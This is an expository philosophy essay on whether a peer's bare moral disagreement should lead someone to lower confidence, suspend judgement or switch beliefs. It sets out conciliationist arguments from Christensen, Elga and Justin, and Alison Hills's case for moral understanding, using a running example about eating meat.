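# Should You Revise a Moral Belief Because Someone Disagrees?

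## What it means to revise a moral belief because of disagreement

People who disagree about a moral question often know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask whether the disagreement itself then gives either side a reason to reconsider. The question also belongs to ethics, because some philosophers hold that a good moral thinker makes up her own mind instead of deferring to others.

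Suppose you think eating meat is morally permissible, and a thoughtful friend thinks it is wrong. You talk it over, and she gives no argument you had not already considered. You have learned only that she went through the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. Should you now be less sure of your view, or even give it up?

Philosophers disagree about whether eating meat is permissible, so a meat eater who talks to them will eventually meet someone like the friend in the example. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 48% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that eating animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 26% towards the view that animal products are permissible but eating animals is not.

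### Facts, reasons and bare disagreement

Most moral arguments between friends involve more than bare disagreement. Your friend might also tell you a fact, such as how factory farms treat their pigs. Nobody in the debate objects to learning facts from other people. Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, is otherwise suspicious of relying on others in ethics, but in *Moral Testimony* (2013) she treats it as common ground that you may trust a friend on whether animals can suffer.

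Or your friend might have raised a moral consideration you had not thought of. Perhaps she points out that you would object to anyone treating a dog this way, and that you should explain the difference. You can weigh that for yourself, and if you change your mind, you do so because you recognise that her point is a good one. Even very strict defenders of independent thinking allow this. Robert Paul Wolff, whose ideal of autonomy led him to anarchism, held that a responsible person may learn about his obligations as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by hearing arguments whose validity he recognises. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, takes Wolff as the most radical case and finds that even his view allows for new arguments and information.

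The dispute is about whether your friend's disagreement alone, without any new facts or reasons, should lead you to revise your moral belief. Philosophers call a moral claim offered without reasons, such as "eating meat is wrong", pure moral testimony.

It matters that your friend had no new argument. If you suspected that she had one she hadn't mentioned, her disagreement would be a sign of evidence you had not seen, and it would be sensible to ask her about it. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, set aside that kind of indirect reliance and concentrate on people who have access to the same evidence. In real conversations, people seldom state a verdict and say nothing more, and you can rarely be certain that you have given a familiar argument the weight it deserves. But bare disagreement is part of most real moral arguments, and its effect is easier to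 see when you consider it on its own.

### Reducing confidence, suspending judgement, switching

Belief comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Say that before the conversation your credence that eating meat is permissible was 0.9. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, distinguishes three things you might do on learning that your friend thinks otherwise:

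- **Reduce confidence.** Your credence drops to 0.75, say. You still believe that eating meat is permissible, but less firmly.
- **Suspend judgement.** Your credence drops to around 0.5. You give up your belief without taking on your friend's, so that you neither believe that eating meat is permissible nor believe that it is wrong.
- **Switch beliefs.** Your credence drops to 0.2. You now believe that eating meat is wrong, and you believe it because she does.

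The numbers are only illustrations. Fritz defines the responses by what you believe afterwards, and there is no agreed level of confidence that counts as belief. But they help show that a person can take a disagreement seriously, and become noticeably less confident, without giving up the view. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, gives an example about free will. You are extremely confident that people have it, and a friend you regard as your equal on the matter only just believes that they don't. If you give her view the same weight as your own and settle halfway between, you may well still believe in free will, but less confidently.

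You can suspend judgement about what is best, but there is no real equivalent when you have to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for her patient. She can suspend judgement, but while she hesitates she is in effect not operating. Similarly, if you are undecided about whether eating meat is permissible, you will still either eat the chicken at dinner or leave it. Changing your credence therefore does not settle what to do, and a person who suspends judgement still has to decide how to act under uncertainty.

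### Why only switching is deference

Many philosophers think there is something wrong, or at least less than ideal, about holding a moral belief on someone else's say-so, even though nobody would object to your forming a belief about the tax code that way. This doesn't imply that giving weight to moral disagreement is wrong, because giving weight to a disagreement is different from believing something on someone's say-so.

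Moral deference means holding a moral belief on the basis of another person's belief rather than on moral reasons. Changing your mind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deference. Fritz illustrates this with a man who already thinks that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and then meets a professional ethicist who agrees. Her sophistication so dazzles him that he loses track of his own reasons, and from then on he holds the belief only because she does. He now defers, though he has not changed his mind. But if a friend's remark sends you back to the arguments and you come to see for yourself why eating meat is wrong, you have changed your mind without deferring.

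Of the three responses, only switching leaves you with a moral belief that rests on your friend's. If you reduce your confidence, you keep your original belief, and it still rests on whatever reasons you had for it. If you suspend judgement, you have no belief on the matter for her opinion to support. Fritz illustrates the difference with a deliberately silly rule that forbids anyone to hold a moral belief once they know that somebody else holds it. Nobody accepts this rule, but it shows that a principle can forbid all moral deference while still allowing people to become less confident or suspend judgement.

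Nguyen gives a more everyday comparison. A student who must do her own mathematics homework breaks that rule if she copies her partner's answer, but not if she works through the problem herself, compares answers, and begins to doubt hers because they differ. In the second case, she has done all the work the rule requires and then checked it.

One might object that the line between lowering your confidence and deferring is too convenient. If eating meat is either permissible or wrong, then lowering your credence that it is permissible from 0.9 to 0.5 raises your credence that it is wrong from 0.1 to 0.5, and the whole of that rise comes from your friend's opinion. If that is respectable, it is hard to see why raising it a little further on her word would be objectionable. Fritz considers a version of this worry and sketches an answer, which is that the norms for credence and outright belief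 may differ. Your credence might have to follow the evidence, including evidence about what reliable people think, while outright moral belief might be subject to a much stricter standard that another person's opinion can seldom meet. Whether this is the right account of belief is an open question, but it is coherent, and that is enough to show that someone can dislike moral deference without being committed to ignoring moral disagreement.

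### Evidence about meat and evidence about your reasoning

On the usual view, your friend's disagreement gives you evidence about yourself, even if she has told you nothing new about animals or morality.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two history professors, Able and Mable, who have read the same books and attended the same seminars. Able concludes that Richard III killed the princes in the Tower, and Mable concludes that he did not. When Able tells Mable his conclusion, he adds nothing to the historical record, but she may reasonably wonder whether she has misread it, since an equally competent colleague read it differently.

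This sort of evidence, which is about how well you have reasoned rather than about the question itself, is called higher-order evidence. Disagreement is only one source of it. Nguyen points out that if you learned you had been on drugs when you judged your friends morally, you would have reason to doubt those judgements, although the drugs have no bearing on whether your friends behaved badly. Similarly, on this account, your friend's dissent about eating meat is evidence about whether you have reasoned well from considerations such as conditions on pig farms, while those conditions are evidence about whether eating meat is permissible.

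If your friend says "eating meat is wrong" to someone who has never thought about the matter, she invites them to form a belief on her word. You already have a view, so the same remark can give you a reason to doubt how you arrived at it. Lee and colleagues explore the position that moral testimony is never a reasonable basis for forming a belief but can sometimes be a reasonable basis for doubting one. On that position, it would be improper to defer to your friend but proper to let her disagreement make you doubt your own view.

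How much a disagreement should shake you depends on how good a judge the other person is. The literature concentrates on disagreement between epistemic peers, people you have reason to think are about as likely as you to be right on the question at hand. Some philosophers use a more demanding definition, on which peers must match in evidence, background knowledge and general intellectual virtues such as reasoning skill and freedom from bias. Cosker-Rowland prefers the definition based on likelihood because a professional mathematician, though a better reasoner than most of us, is no more likely than we are to get 4 × 12 right, and so seems to be our equal on that question.

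On the likelihood definition, you and your friend can be peers even if your friend knows more about farming and you have spent longer on the philosophy, because these advantages can cancel out. Exact equality is rare, though, and often you will have no idea how the two of you compare. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, suggests treating such cases like disagreements between peers, since you have no more reason to think yourself better placed than worse placed.

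You can think someone is as likely as you are to judge a question correctly without thinking she is as likely to be right if the two of you disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, but you are 95% sure that if she denied it, she would be the one who was wrong. In the second, two students know from long experience that when their answers to a math problem differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. Each student therefore accepts in advance that a disagreement is as likely to be her own mistake as the other's. Whether you should revise a moral belief depends a good deal on which case your disagreement with your friend resembles, but moral questions usually have no answer sheet from which to compile a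 track record.

### Truth, and two questions about revising

Talk of being right and making mistakes assumes that moral judgements can be true or false, which not everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a long line of philosophers, including nihilists, relativists and expressivists, who use moral disagreement as an argument against objective moral truth. The debate over whether to revise mostly accepts the assumption. Fritz, for example, sets aside non-cognitivism, the family of views on which moral judgements are not beliefs, and asks what you should do if they are. Giving up on moral truth would not obviously help someone who wants to stand firm against the friend, either. Hills observes that someone who thought there was no moral truth, knowledge or justified belief should presumably stop making moral judgements, which is very different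 from insisting on making up her own mind.

Given that assumption, there are three main positions. Conciliationists hold that when you learn that a peer disagrees, you must move your credence towards theirs. Defenders of steadfastness hold that you may often keep both your belief and your confidence. Hills defends steadfastness on specifically moral grounds, arguing that you should aim to understand why a moral claim is true and that the mere fact that someone disagrees cannot help you do that.

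These positions answer two different questions. One is whether revising is epistemically rational, meaning the right response to your evidence if you want to believe what is true. The other is whether revising is morally good thinking, the sort of thing a conscientious person does when she decides how to live. Nguyen separates them with an analogy from criminal law. If the police take a bloody knife from your home without a warrant, the knife may be excellent evidence of your guilt, but the court should still ignore it. Similarly, someone could accept that your friend's disagreement is good evidence that you have made a mistake, but hold that it is wrong to use it. Showing again that peers are reliable would not refute this view. And proof that your friend's opinion is worthless as evidence would make it irrational to revise your belief because of it, whatever one thinks about autonomy.

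The epistemic question is also ambiguous. It could be about whether you respond reasonably to the disagreement or about whether the belief you end up with is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he has five pets and an old house. He searches upstairs and finds nobody. Given what he already believes, he sensibly concludes that the intruder must be downstairs, but that belief is still unreasonable. Similarly, if you never had a decent reason to think that eating meat is permissible, you could respond correctly to your friend's dissent by lowering your confidence from 0.9 to 0.75 and still be far more confident than you should be.

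Philosophers who object to relying on others in ethics disagree about which of the two questions they are answering. Robert Hopkins holds that you have a right to a moral belief only if you are aware of the reasons for it, and he presents this as a moral requirement. On that view, a person could be morally right to turn down knowledge that was available to her. Hills resists this split between morality and epistemic rationality. She argues that understanding is a legitimate aim of belief alongside knowledge, so someone who passes up moral knowledge to work the matter out for herself need not be epistemically irrational.

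## The case for revising: a peer's disagreement as evidence of error

The standard argument for conciliationism begins with an example that has nothing to do with ethics. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. He and one of his friends each work out the shares in their heads, and he gets $43 while she gets $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight or has drunk much more wine than the other, and both feel about as sure of their answer as they normally do. Christensen thinks he should clearly become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, a little more tentatively, that he should give the two figures roughly equal credence.

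Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates the same idea with two thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past. Yours reads 68 degrees and your friend's reads 72. It would be unreasonable to keep believing that it is 68 degrees just because your own thermometer gave that reading. Kelly goes on to reject the equal treatment of peers that this example seems to support.

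Unlike an instrument reading, a belief comes with reasoning you can go over, but Christensen argues that finding your own reasoning convincing is no reason to think the other person is more likely to be wrong. He imagines two weather forecasters with the same training and data and equally good records. Before they start work, they ask who would be more likely to have made a mistake if one of them put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Both should say that each would be equally likely to have made it. They then make their forecasts and disagree in exactly this way. Each forecaster's reasoning now seems convincing to them, but both knew beforehand that it would, so neither has learned anything that would justify a different answer.

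### Equal weight and the independence requirement

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this thought into a general rule, which he calls the equal weight view. On this view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had, before thinking the question through, that you would be the one who was right in a disagreement like this.

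"Before" need not mean earlier in time. If you made up your mind about meat years before you met your friend, you can set aside your reasoning about meat and go by everything else you know about the two of you. The circumstances of the disagreement count too. Suppose your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have been 80% confident that she would be the one mistaken if you disagreed on a hot day. If today is hot, you should be 80% confident that you are right. Despite its name, the rule also covers people who are better or worse judges than you, and it gives equal weight only to people who judge as well as you do.

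Elga's main argument is that favouring your own opinion over a peer's leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose you watch a long series of horse races with a friend whom you consider an equally good judge, and nobody ever tells you the results. Whenever you disagree about the winner, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy of them. You would conclude that you were the better judge, just from comparing your friend's opinions with your own and marking her down where they differed. This would be absurd even if you did happen to be the better judge, because comparing opinions gave you no evidence of that.

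The rule works only if you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question when you decide how far to trust your friend's opinion on it. Christensen states this as a separate principle, the independence requirement, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*.

Without this requirement, you could dismiss your friend's disagreement by reasoning that eating meat is permissible, so she is mistaken in thinking it wrong, and her opinion gives you no reason to reconsider. If your belief is true, the argument's premises are true too. But anyone could use the same argument against anyone who disagrees with them. A diner who got $43 could use it against 17 expert calculators who all got $45, and Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational for him to stay as confident as before, even if $43 turned out to be correct.

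The requirement still allows you to decide that a dissenter is not your peer. You can discount your friend's opinion because she is drunk, because she has missed some of the evidence, or because people in her position tend to be biased. Christensen's example is a parent who is confident that her child is the best violinist in the school. You know that parents tend to overrate their children, so you can discount her opinion without relying on your own view of the child's playing.

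### How far a disagreement should move you

A simple model gives a rough idea of the size of the change. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether eating meat is permissible, and suppose that the two answers are equally likely before either of you thinks about it. You get such questions right with probability r1, your friend gets them right with probability r2, and her mistakes are independent of yours. You answer yes and she answers no, so exactly one of you is right. There are two ways this could have come about:

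- You are right and she is wrong, which has probability r1(1 − r2).
- She is right and you are wrong, which has probability (1 − r1)r2.

You know that one of these has happened. Your credence that you are right should therefore be the first probability divided by the sum of both:

r1(1 − r2) / [r1(1 − r2) + (1 − r1)r2]

If you and your friend are each right 80% of the time, the probability that you are right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is the same. Your credence falls from 0.8 to 0.16/0.32, which is 0.5. If you are right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.27 and 0.07, and your credence falls from 0.9 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. You keep your belief in this case, but your chance of being wrong has roughly doubled, even though your friend is a worse judge than you.

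In terms of odds, the formula divides your odds of being right by your friend's. Someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Equal odds cancel, however high they are, so two people who are each right 99% of the time should both end up at 0.5 when they disagree, just like two people who are each right 60% of the time. Being very sure is therefore not by itself an answer to a peer, who has been just as reliable in the past.

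The same calculation applies to the three responses to your vegetarian friend. You began with a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is permissible. Dropping to 0.75 is correct if she gets such questions right 75% of the time, and dropping to 0.5 is correct if she is as reliable as you are. Dropping to 0.2, which means switching to her view, is correct only if she is right about 97% of the time.

Conciliationists sometimes describe their view as splitting the difference between two credences, but this is not always good advice. In Christensen's example, you reach a credence of 0.92 and then learn that a peer, reasoning in much the same way, has reached 0.91. Splitting the difference would make you slightly less confident. But your peer has in effect confirmed your result, so you should become more confident. On the assumptions of the model, your credence should rise to about 0.99.

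### Which assumptions carry the result

The assumption of even prior odds is easy to relax. If you had independent reason to favour one answer at the start, and neither your reliability nor your peer's depends on which answer is true, your opposing judgments cancel out and you return to your initial credence, which need not be 0.5.

When two equally reliable people disagree, each can be equally likely to be right even if their errors are not independent. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, takes figures from an earlier paper by Carey and applies them to two copy editors counting the mistakes in texts. The editors agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the remaining 10% of the time, when each is right in half the cases. Each editor is therefore right 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about at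 least a quarter of the texts, so they clearly tend to err on the same texts.

Independence matters much more if one of you is the better judge. Suppose you are right 90% of the time and your friend 70%, but she is never right when you are wrong. Then every disagreement is her mistake, and you can ignore it. Independence also matters when several people disagree with you. If everyone is right 80% of the time and two peers independently reject your answer, your credence should fall to 0.5 after the first disagreement and 0.2 after the second. If the second peer copied the first, it should stay at 0.5.

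The model also assumes there are only two possible answers. Both diners could be wrong, so if they treat $43 and $45 as equally likely, they should give each figure a credence somewhat below 0.5.

The most important assumption is that you can estimate r1 and r2 without using your answer to the disputed question. If you could use it, you could make r2 as low as you liked. The formula therefore relies on the independence requirement, which is a rule about how you assess people and is separate from the assumption that their errors are independent. In the restaurant case, you can estimate r1 and r2 from past bills. For moral questions, you have no record as clear as that, so your estimates will be much less certain.

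### Does equal weight throw away the original evidence?

Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose that you and a peer study the same evidence for a hypothesis. The evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and you correctly arrive at a credence of 0.2. Your peer misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If you split the difference, you both end up at 0.5, and you would have ended up there whatever the evidence supported, as long as your initial credences were the same. Kelly finds it implausible that you should have to move as far as your peer does when only you judged the evidence correctly.

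He adds a case in which both peers are wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one of them arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They both move to 0.8, and the equal weight view seems to count this as reasonable.

Christensen replies that conciliationism only tells you how to respond to one piece of evidence, your peer's opinion, so nobody should expect it to undo every other mistake you have made. The two overconfident peers have responded properly to each other, but their belief is still unreasonable, much like Jack's belief that there must be an intruder downstairs. In the first case, the peer who started at 0.8 already had good reason to lower her confidence before she met you. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 makes your own belief worse, but only because your peer's opinion was misleading evidence, and following misleading evidence is not irrational.

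Kelly also asks how, if you and your peer have the same evidence and the same credence after comparing notes, that credence can be reasonable for you and unreasonable for her. Christensen answers that a fact can be important evidence for one person and not for another. If he has taken a pill that may have distorted his algebra, he has reason to doubt his algebra, but you have no reason to doubt yours. Similarly, your peer's opinion can serve as a check on your reasoning, but your own opinion can't, since you don't confirm a calculation by noticing that you got that answer.

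Christensen's reply answers the charge that conciliationists ignore the original evidence, but it reduces conciliationism to a view about how far a disagreement should move you, not what you should believe all things considered. The reply also leaves open how far you should move if you judged the evidence correctly. Christensen thinks you should move to a credence of about 0.5, while Kelly thinks your correct assessment should count for more than that.

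### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too. Justin sets out an argument by Dixon, who concludes that there is no hope for the view. On this argument, peers who know they disagree about something should suspend judgement on it. Peers know they disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend judgement on it. Dixon adds that a clever defence won't help, because peers will almost certainly dispute its premises, and conciliationists would then have to suspend judgement on those too.

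Justin replies that conciliationists should talk about credences instead of always recommending suspending judgment. Suppose eight peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have a credence of 0.1. The average is 0.66, so all ten could follow conciliationism and still think it more likely true than false. The same goes for the disputed premises of a defence.

This shows that conciliationism could avoid undermining itself. Whether it does depends on what philosophers actually think, and Justin himself describes the reception of the view as largely negative. Christensen accepts that if half the peers who read his paper carefully were unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think that they were the ones missing something, it would be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident in its conclusions. That is uncomfortable for a defender of the view, but a principle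 can be true even if nobody is entitled to be sure of it. And someone who gives conciliationism a 50% chance of being true can hardly ignore her friend's opinion just because conciliationism might be false.

### What Justin keeps and what he gives up

Justin defends conciliationism partly by weakening its claims. He keeps the independence requirement but narrows it, so that you need to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If you and your friend are equals on the familiar arguments about meat, you can't use those arguments to judge her less reliable, but you could use evidence from outside that shared body of arguments. He admits that it is often unclear what belongs to it.

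He also limits equal weight to actual disagreements, which make it more likely that you have made a mistake. The mere possibility of disagreement isn't new evidence, because you already knew that someone could disagree with you.

Justin also defines peers differently, as people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs, whether or not they are equally rational. This lets him avoid relying on the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence supports only one fully rational level of confidence. Kelly thinks that the equal weight view depends on this thesis and that the thesis is false. On Justin's version, you and your friend might both be perfectly rational, but you can't both be right, and that is enough to raise the question of who is mistaken. Christensen has similarly told the interview site 3:16 that he used to think conciliationism and uniqueness were intimately related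 but now thinks they are pretty much separate issues.

Justin doesn't settle the largest question, which is whether evidence about your reasoning should change your belief about the matter itself. Some philosophers think it should not. But then you could end up thinking "I'm no more likely than she is to be right about this, and I'm 90% sure that eating meat is permissible", which sounds incoherent. Justin takes it as a plausible working hypothesis that such evidence should change your belief, and argues that conciliationism probably follows from it.

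Even this conditional conclusion raises some difficulty for people who want to stand firm when a peer disagrees. Justin describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that she may be short of oxygen and that pilots in that condition get such calculations right only half the time. It would be reckless for her to carry on as confidently as before. Anyone who agrees, but thinks you can ignore a peer's disagreement, has to explain how it differs from the pilot's evidence that she may be short of oxygen.

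### Why morals should be no exception

If moral questions have right answers, the same reasoning applies to ethics as long as people can make moral mistakes that others can help detect.

There is good evidence that people get moral questions wrong. Cosker-Rowland cites a survey in which 35% of tenured moral philosophers favoured deontology (centred on duties), 23% consequentialism (centred on outcomes), 12% virtue ethics (centred on character) and 30% something else. If one of these theories is right, at least 65% of these philosophers are wrong. They may still agree about many particular cases, but this much error among specialists suggests that moral errors are not rare.

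People also have a stake in the answers to moral questions. If you enjoy meat, it suits you to conclude that eating it is permissible, and if you had grown up in a vegetarian family, you might well have concluded the opposite. You are in something like the position of the violinist's parent. Your friend has biases too, but if they differ from yours, she will tend to make different mistakes, so her opinion is a useful check on yours. For the same reason, agreement from someone with your tastes and upbringing should reassure you less.

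Checking matters more when a mistake would hurt someone else. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she herself has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She is morally obliged to have someone check the dose, even if she is among the 1% who don't make mistakes, because she can't reasonably be confident enough to go ahead. Similarly, if you wrongly believe that eating meat is acceptable, animals suffer. It would be strange if you had to take other people's opinions into account when calculating a dose but could disregard them when deciding whether it is acceptable to kill a pig. And when a friend's disagreement leads you to recheck an argument, you sometimes find that you accepted a weak step because you liked the conclusion.

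Moral disagreement is so common that heeding it might leave us unsure of almost everything. Elga thinks we would lose confidence less often than this suggests, because people seldom regard their moral opponents as peers. Christensen is more willing to accept the loss of confidence. He thinks disagreement is widespread where evidence is poor or people respond to it badly. He counts parts of morality among those areas, which would mean that moral judgements need more checking than arithmetic does.

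Another objection is that taking other people's moral opinions into account would violate your autonomy. Cosker-Rowland replies that conciliationism asks you to be guided by those opinions to some extent, not to obey them blindly. Exempting moral beliefs from conciliationism would need some other justification, and it can't be greater reliability, because we are no more reliable about ethics than about restaurant bills.

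## Hills's case against revising: the aim of moral understanding

In *The Beloved Self*, Hills (2010) gives a different reason for exempting moral beliefs from revision. She argues that a good moral agent tries to understand why moral claims are true, and that another person's bare opinion can't help with that. This reason applies even if you are no better a judge than the person who disagrees with you, and even if her opinion is good evidence that you are wrong. Hills had set out her account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and in the book she applied it to disagreement.

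### Making up your own mind

Suppose someone tells you that a 1% rise in sales tax will bring in a certain amount. Hills (2015) says in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* that you might check that they know about tax and have thought carefully about the matter, and if so, you should believe them. But if they tell you that raising sales tax is morally wrong, Hills says you should ask them why, because you want an explanation you can follow and then accept or reject for yourself.

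Hills finds none of several simple explanations for this difference adequate. One is that there is no good evidence for any moral judgement, but then moral arguments would be as worthless as moral testimony. Another is that other people are unreliable about morality. Many are, but it is implausible that everyone else is much less reliable than you, and if you know someone who judges better than you do, trusting her seems responsible. A third is that your own evidence is so strong that nobody's opinion could matter. That may be true of torturing innocent children, but many moral questions have no obvious answer. Hills is also unconvinced by appeals to autonomy, because someone would still have to explain why moral beliefs need to be autonomous when beliefs about tax revenue don't.

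Hills starts from the claim that people often decline to defer on a moral question because they think they should settle it for themselves, even when they don't think the other person is unreliable. She cites a study by Hussar and Harris of vegetarian children under ten whose families ate meat. The children usually gave animal welfare as their reason, and they would have condemned themselves for eating meat as they would for other moral wrongs. They had apparently ignored their families' view that meat was fine. Hills admits that the study is inconclusive, since the children might have taken their view from someone outside the family. In any case, her claim is about how people should make moral judgements, which a study of how they do make them can't establish.

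### Six abilities

Suppose your friend is right that it is wrong to eat pork from factory farms, and that it is wrong because pigs suffer terribly for the sake of a small pleasure. On Hills's account, to understand why it is wrong you must judge that it is wrong and that this is the reason. You must also be able, in the right sort of circumstances, to do six things:

1. Follow an explanation that someone else gives. When your friend describes how the pigs live and points out that you could eat something else, you see why that makes eating the pork wrong.
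2. Explain it in your own words, for example to a brother who asks why you have stopped buying bacon.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. If you learn how much the pigs suffer and how little people gain, you can work out that eating the pork is wrong, or probably wrong.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. If hens suffer in cages so that eggs can be slightly cheaper, you can work out that buying those eggs is wrong too.
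5. Give the right reason when you have only the conclusion. If someone tells you that eating the pork is wrong, you mention the pigs' suffering and not the salt in bacon.
6. Give the right reason in a similar case. If someone tells you that buying the eggs is wrong, you can say that it is because of what happens to the hens.

Someone who had memorised your friend's explanation could repeat it to her brother, but she might have nothing to say about eggs. Hills requires each ability only to some extent, and how full an explanation you need depends on your circumstances. You can understand why a sales tax is wrong by seeing that it unfairly burdens the worse off, even if you can't say what ultimately makes a burden unfair. You also don't have to go through the reasoning every time. A virtuous person might just see that something is wrong, as long as she is responding to the right reasons.

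Understanding, like knowledge, requires truth. If it is permissible to eat the pork, nobody understands why it is wrong, however fluently they explain it. You can also think you understand when you don't. So if you and your friend disagree about whether eating the pork is permissible, you may each think you understand the matter, although at most one of you does.

### Knowledge without understanding, and understanding without knowledge

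If a reliable person tells you that eating the pork is wrong, you can know that it is wrong and still lack all the abilities on the list. Hills thinks you can even know why it is wrong without understanding why, if you have learned the reason but can't use it.

More surprisingly, Hills thinks you can understand without knowing. Suppose you read in a textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for the deaths of millions, and you conclude that he was evil. The textbook is otherwise full of mistakes, so you were lucky that it got this right. She says you don't know that he was evil, because your judgement rests on an unreliable source. But you may still understand why he was evil, since you judged correctly and for the right reason.

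She treats widespread disagreement in the same way. Suppose many people whose judgement you had thought perfectly good tell you that your moral view is false. Hills says that their testimony would defeat your grounds for knowing it, so you could not know it even if you kept believing it. You could still understand why your view was true, if it was true and you had judged it so for the right reason. She therefore accepts much of what conciliationists say about the power of disagreement, at least over knowledge, but disagrees with them about whether knowledge should be your aim.

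Many philosophers doubt that understanding why something is true differs from knowing why it is true. Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. Hills thinks the most important question here is whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in ways that affect how far you can get it by trusting testimony. Knowing how to ride a bicycle, for example, may be a kind of knowledge, but it is hard to learn from a description.

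### Why you can't simply take over someone's understanding

If a friend who knows that the last train leaves at 11:40 tells you so, you now know it too. But if she understands why eating pork is wrong and tells you that it is wrong, you don't yet understand why, because you haven't gained any of the abilities that make up her understanding. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim, which usually takes practice.

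Hills thinks you can lack moral understanding even after your friend tells you why something is wrong. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can give people knowledge of moral reasons, and that people can then act for those reasons. They report that Hills accepts the first claim and rejects the second. On her view, you might know from your friend that eating pork is wrong because of what the pigs suffer, and still not grasp how their suffering makes it wrong.

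Other people can still help you. When you talk the problem through with your friend and assess what she says, you exercise the abilities you are trying to acquire. In a 2019 paper, Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching: transmission, in which the learner trusts the speaker and gets second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which results in first-hand knowledge.

### What understanding is for

Hills gives three reasons for wanting moral understanding. The first is that it helps you judge new cases correctly. Someone who knows that eating pork is wrong but not why has to ask her adviser again about eggs and leather.

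The second reason is that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons in what she thinks as well as in what she does and feels. Hills imagines that a very ill friend asks you to help her kill herself. You don't know what to do, so you ask your parish priest, whom you rightly hold in the highest regard, and he tells you that helping her is acceptable. If you trust him, you both know what you may do, but only he has responded to the reasons, because you have no idea what they are. Hills says that you may mean well and do the right thing, but you fall short of full virtue.

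The third reason concerns the moral worth of your actions. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make his action right, so she says it isn't morally worthy.

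Markovits disagrees. She thinks that acting on moral testimony can be worthy in the same way as taking a medicine because your doctor tells you to. The doctor's advice gives you a good reason to take it, so you do the right thing for the right reason, even if you know nothing about pharmacology. Hills replies that the doctor still has an expertise that you lack, and that Markovits has trouble recognising the corresponding difference between a person who sees for herself what is right and a person who has to ask. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the conclusion that acting on your own understanding is better. The person who asks might still deserve a good deal of credit.

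The first of these reasons gives little support for ignoring a reliable friend. If you only wanted to judge pork, eggs and leather correctly, you could use your own judgement where it was good and consult your friend where hers was better. Hills's case for relying on yourself therefore depends mainly on virtue and on acting for the right reasons.

### From understanding to disagreement

So far this is an argument about trusting someone when you don't know what to think. Hills extends it to cases in which you already have a view and someone rejects it. Drawing on Fritz's quotations from *The Beloved Self*, one can set out the argument like this:

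1. A good moral agent aims at moral understanding, so she tries to base her moral beliefs on the reasons that make them true.
2. Evidence for a moral claim is explanatory if it could be used to explain why the claim is true, and otherwise non-explanatory.
3. The fact that somebody believes a moral claim is non-explanatory evidence for it.
4. Someone who lets non-explanatory evidence influence a moral belief does not hold that belief for the right reasons.
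5. So a good moral agent gives no weight to the mere fact that someone disagrees with her, even if that person is her peer. She relies on her own best judgement.

Facts about how farmers treat pigs could explain why eating pork is wrong, so they are explanatory evidence. Your friend's belief that it is wrong is not explanatory evidence, because her believing it doesn't make it wrong. Fritz notes that Hills still allows that an opinion can be significant and relevant evidence. The third premise is therefore compatible with your friend being reliable, so you can't refute it by showing that she has an excellent track record.

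The fourth premise is much more controversial. Hills supports it by saying that if you give weight to non-explanatory evidence, the structure of your beliefs no longer mirrors morality. If eating pork is wrong, it is wrong because of something about pigs and people's reasons for eating them, and your belief should depend on the same things. She also calls another person's judgement a "rival basis" for belief. In her view, it is at best worthless, because you need to find the proper basis anyway, and at worst harmful, because it may make you less likely to find it.

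Hills's argument is persuasive when applied to someone who believes that eating pork is wrong because her pastor says so. It is less clearly right about someone who becomes a little less sure that eating pork is permissible when her friend disagrees, since her belief still rests on her own reasons. Fritz rejects the argument at this point, and Nguyen defends using other people's disagreement as a check on your own thinking.

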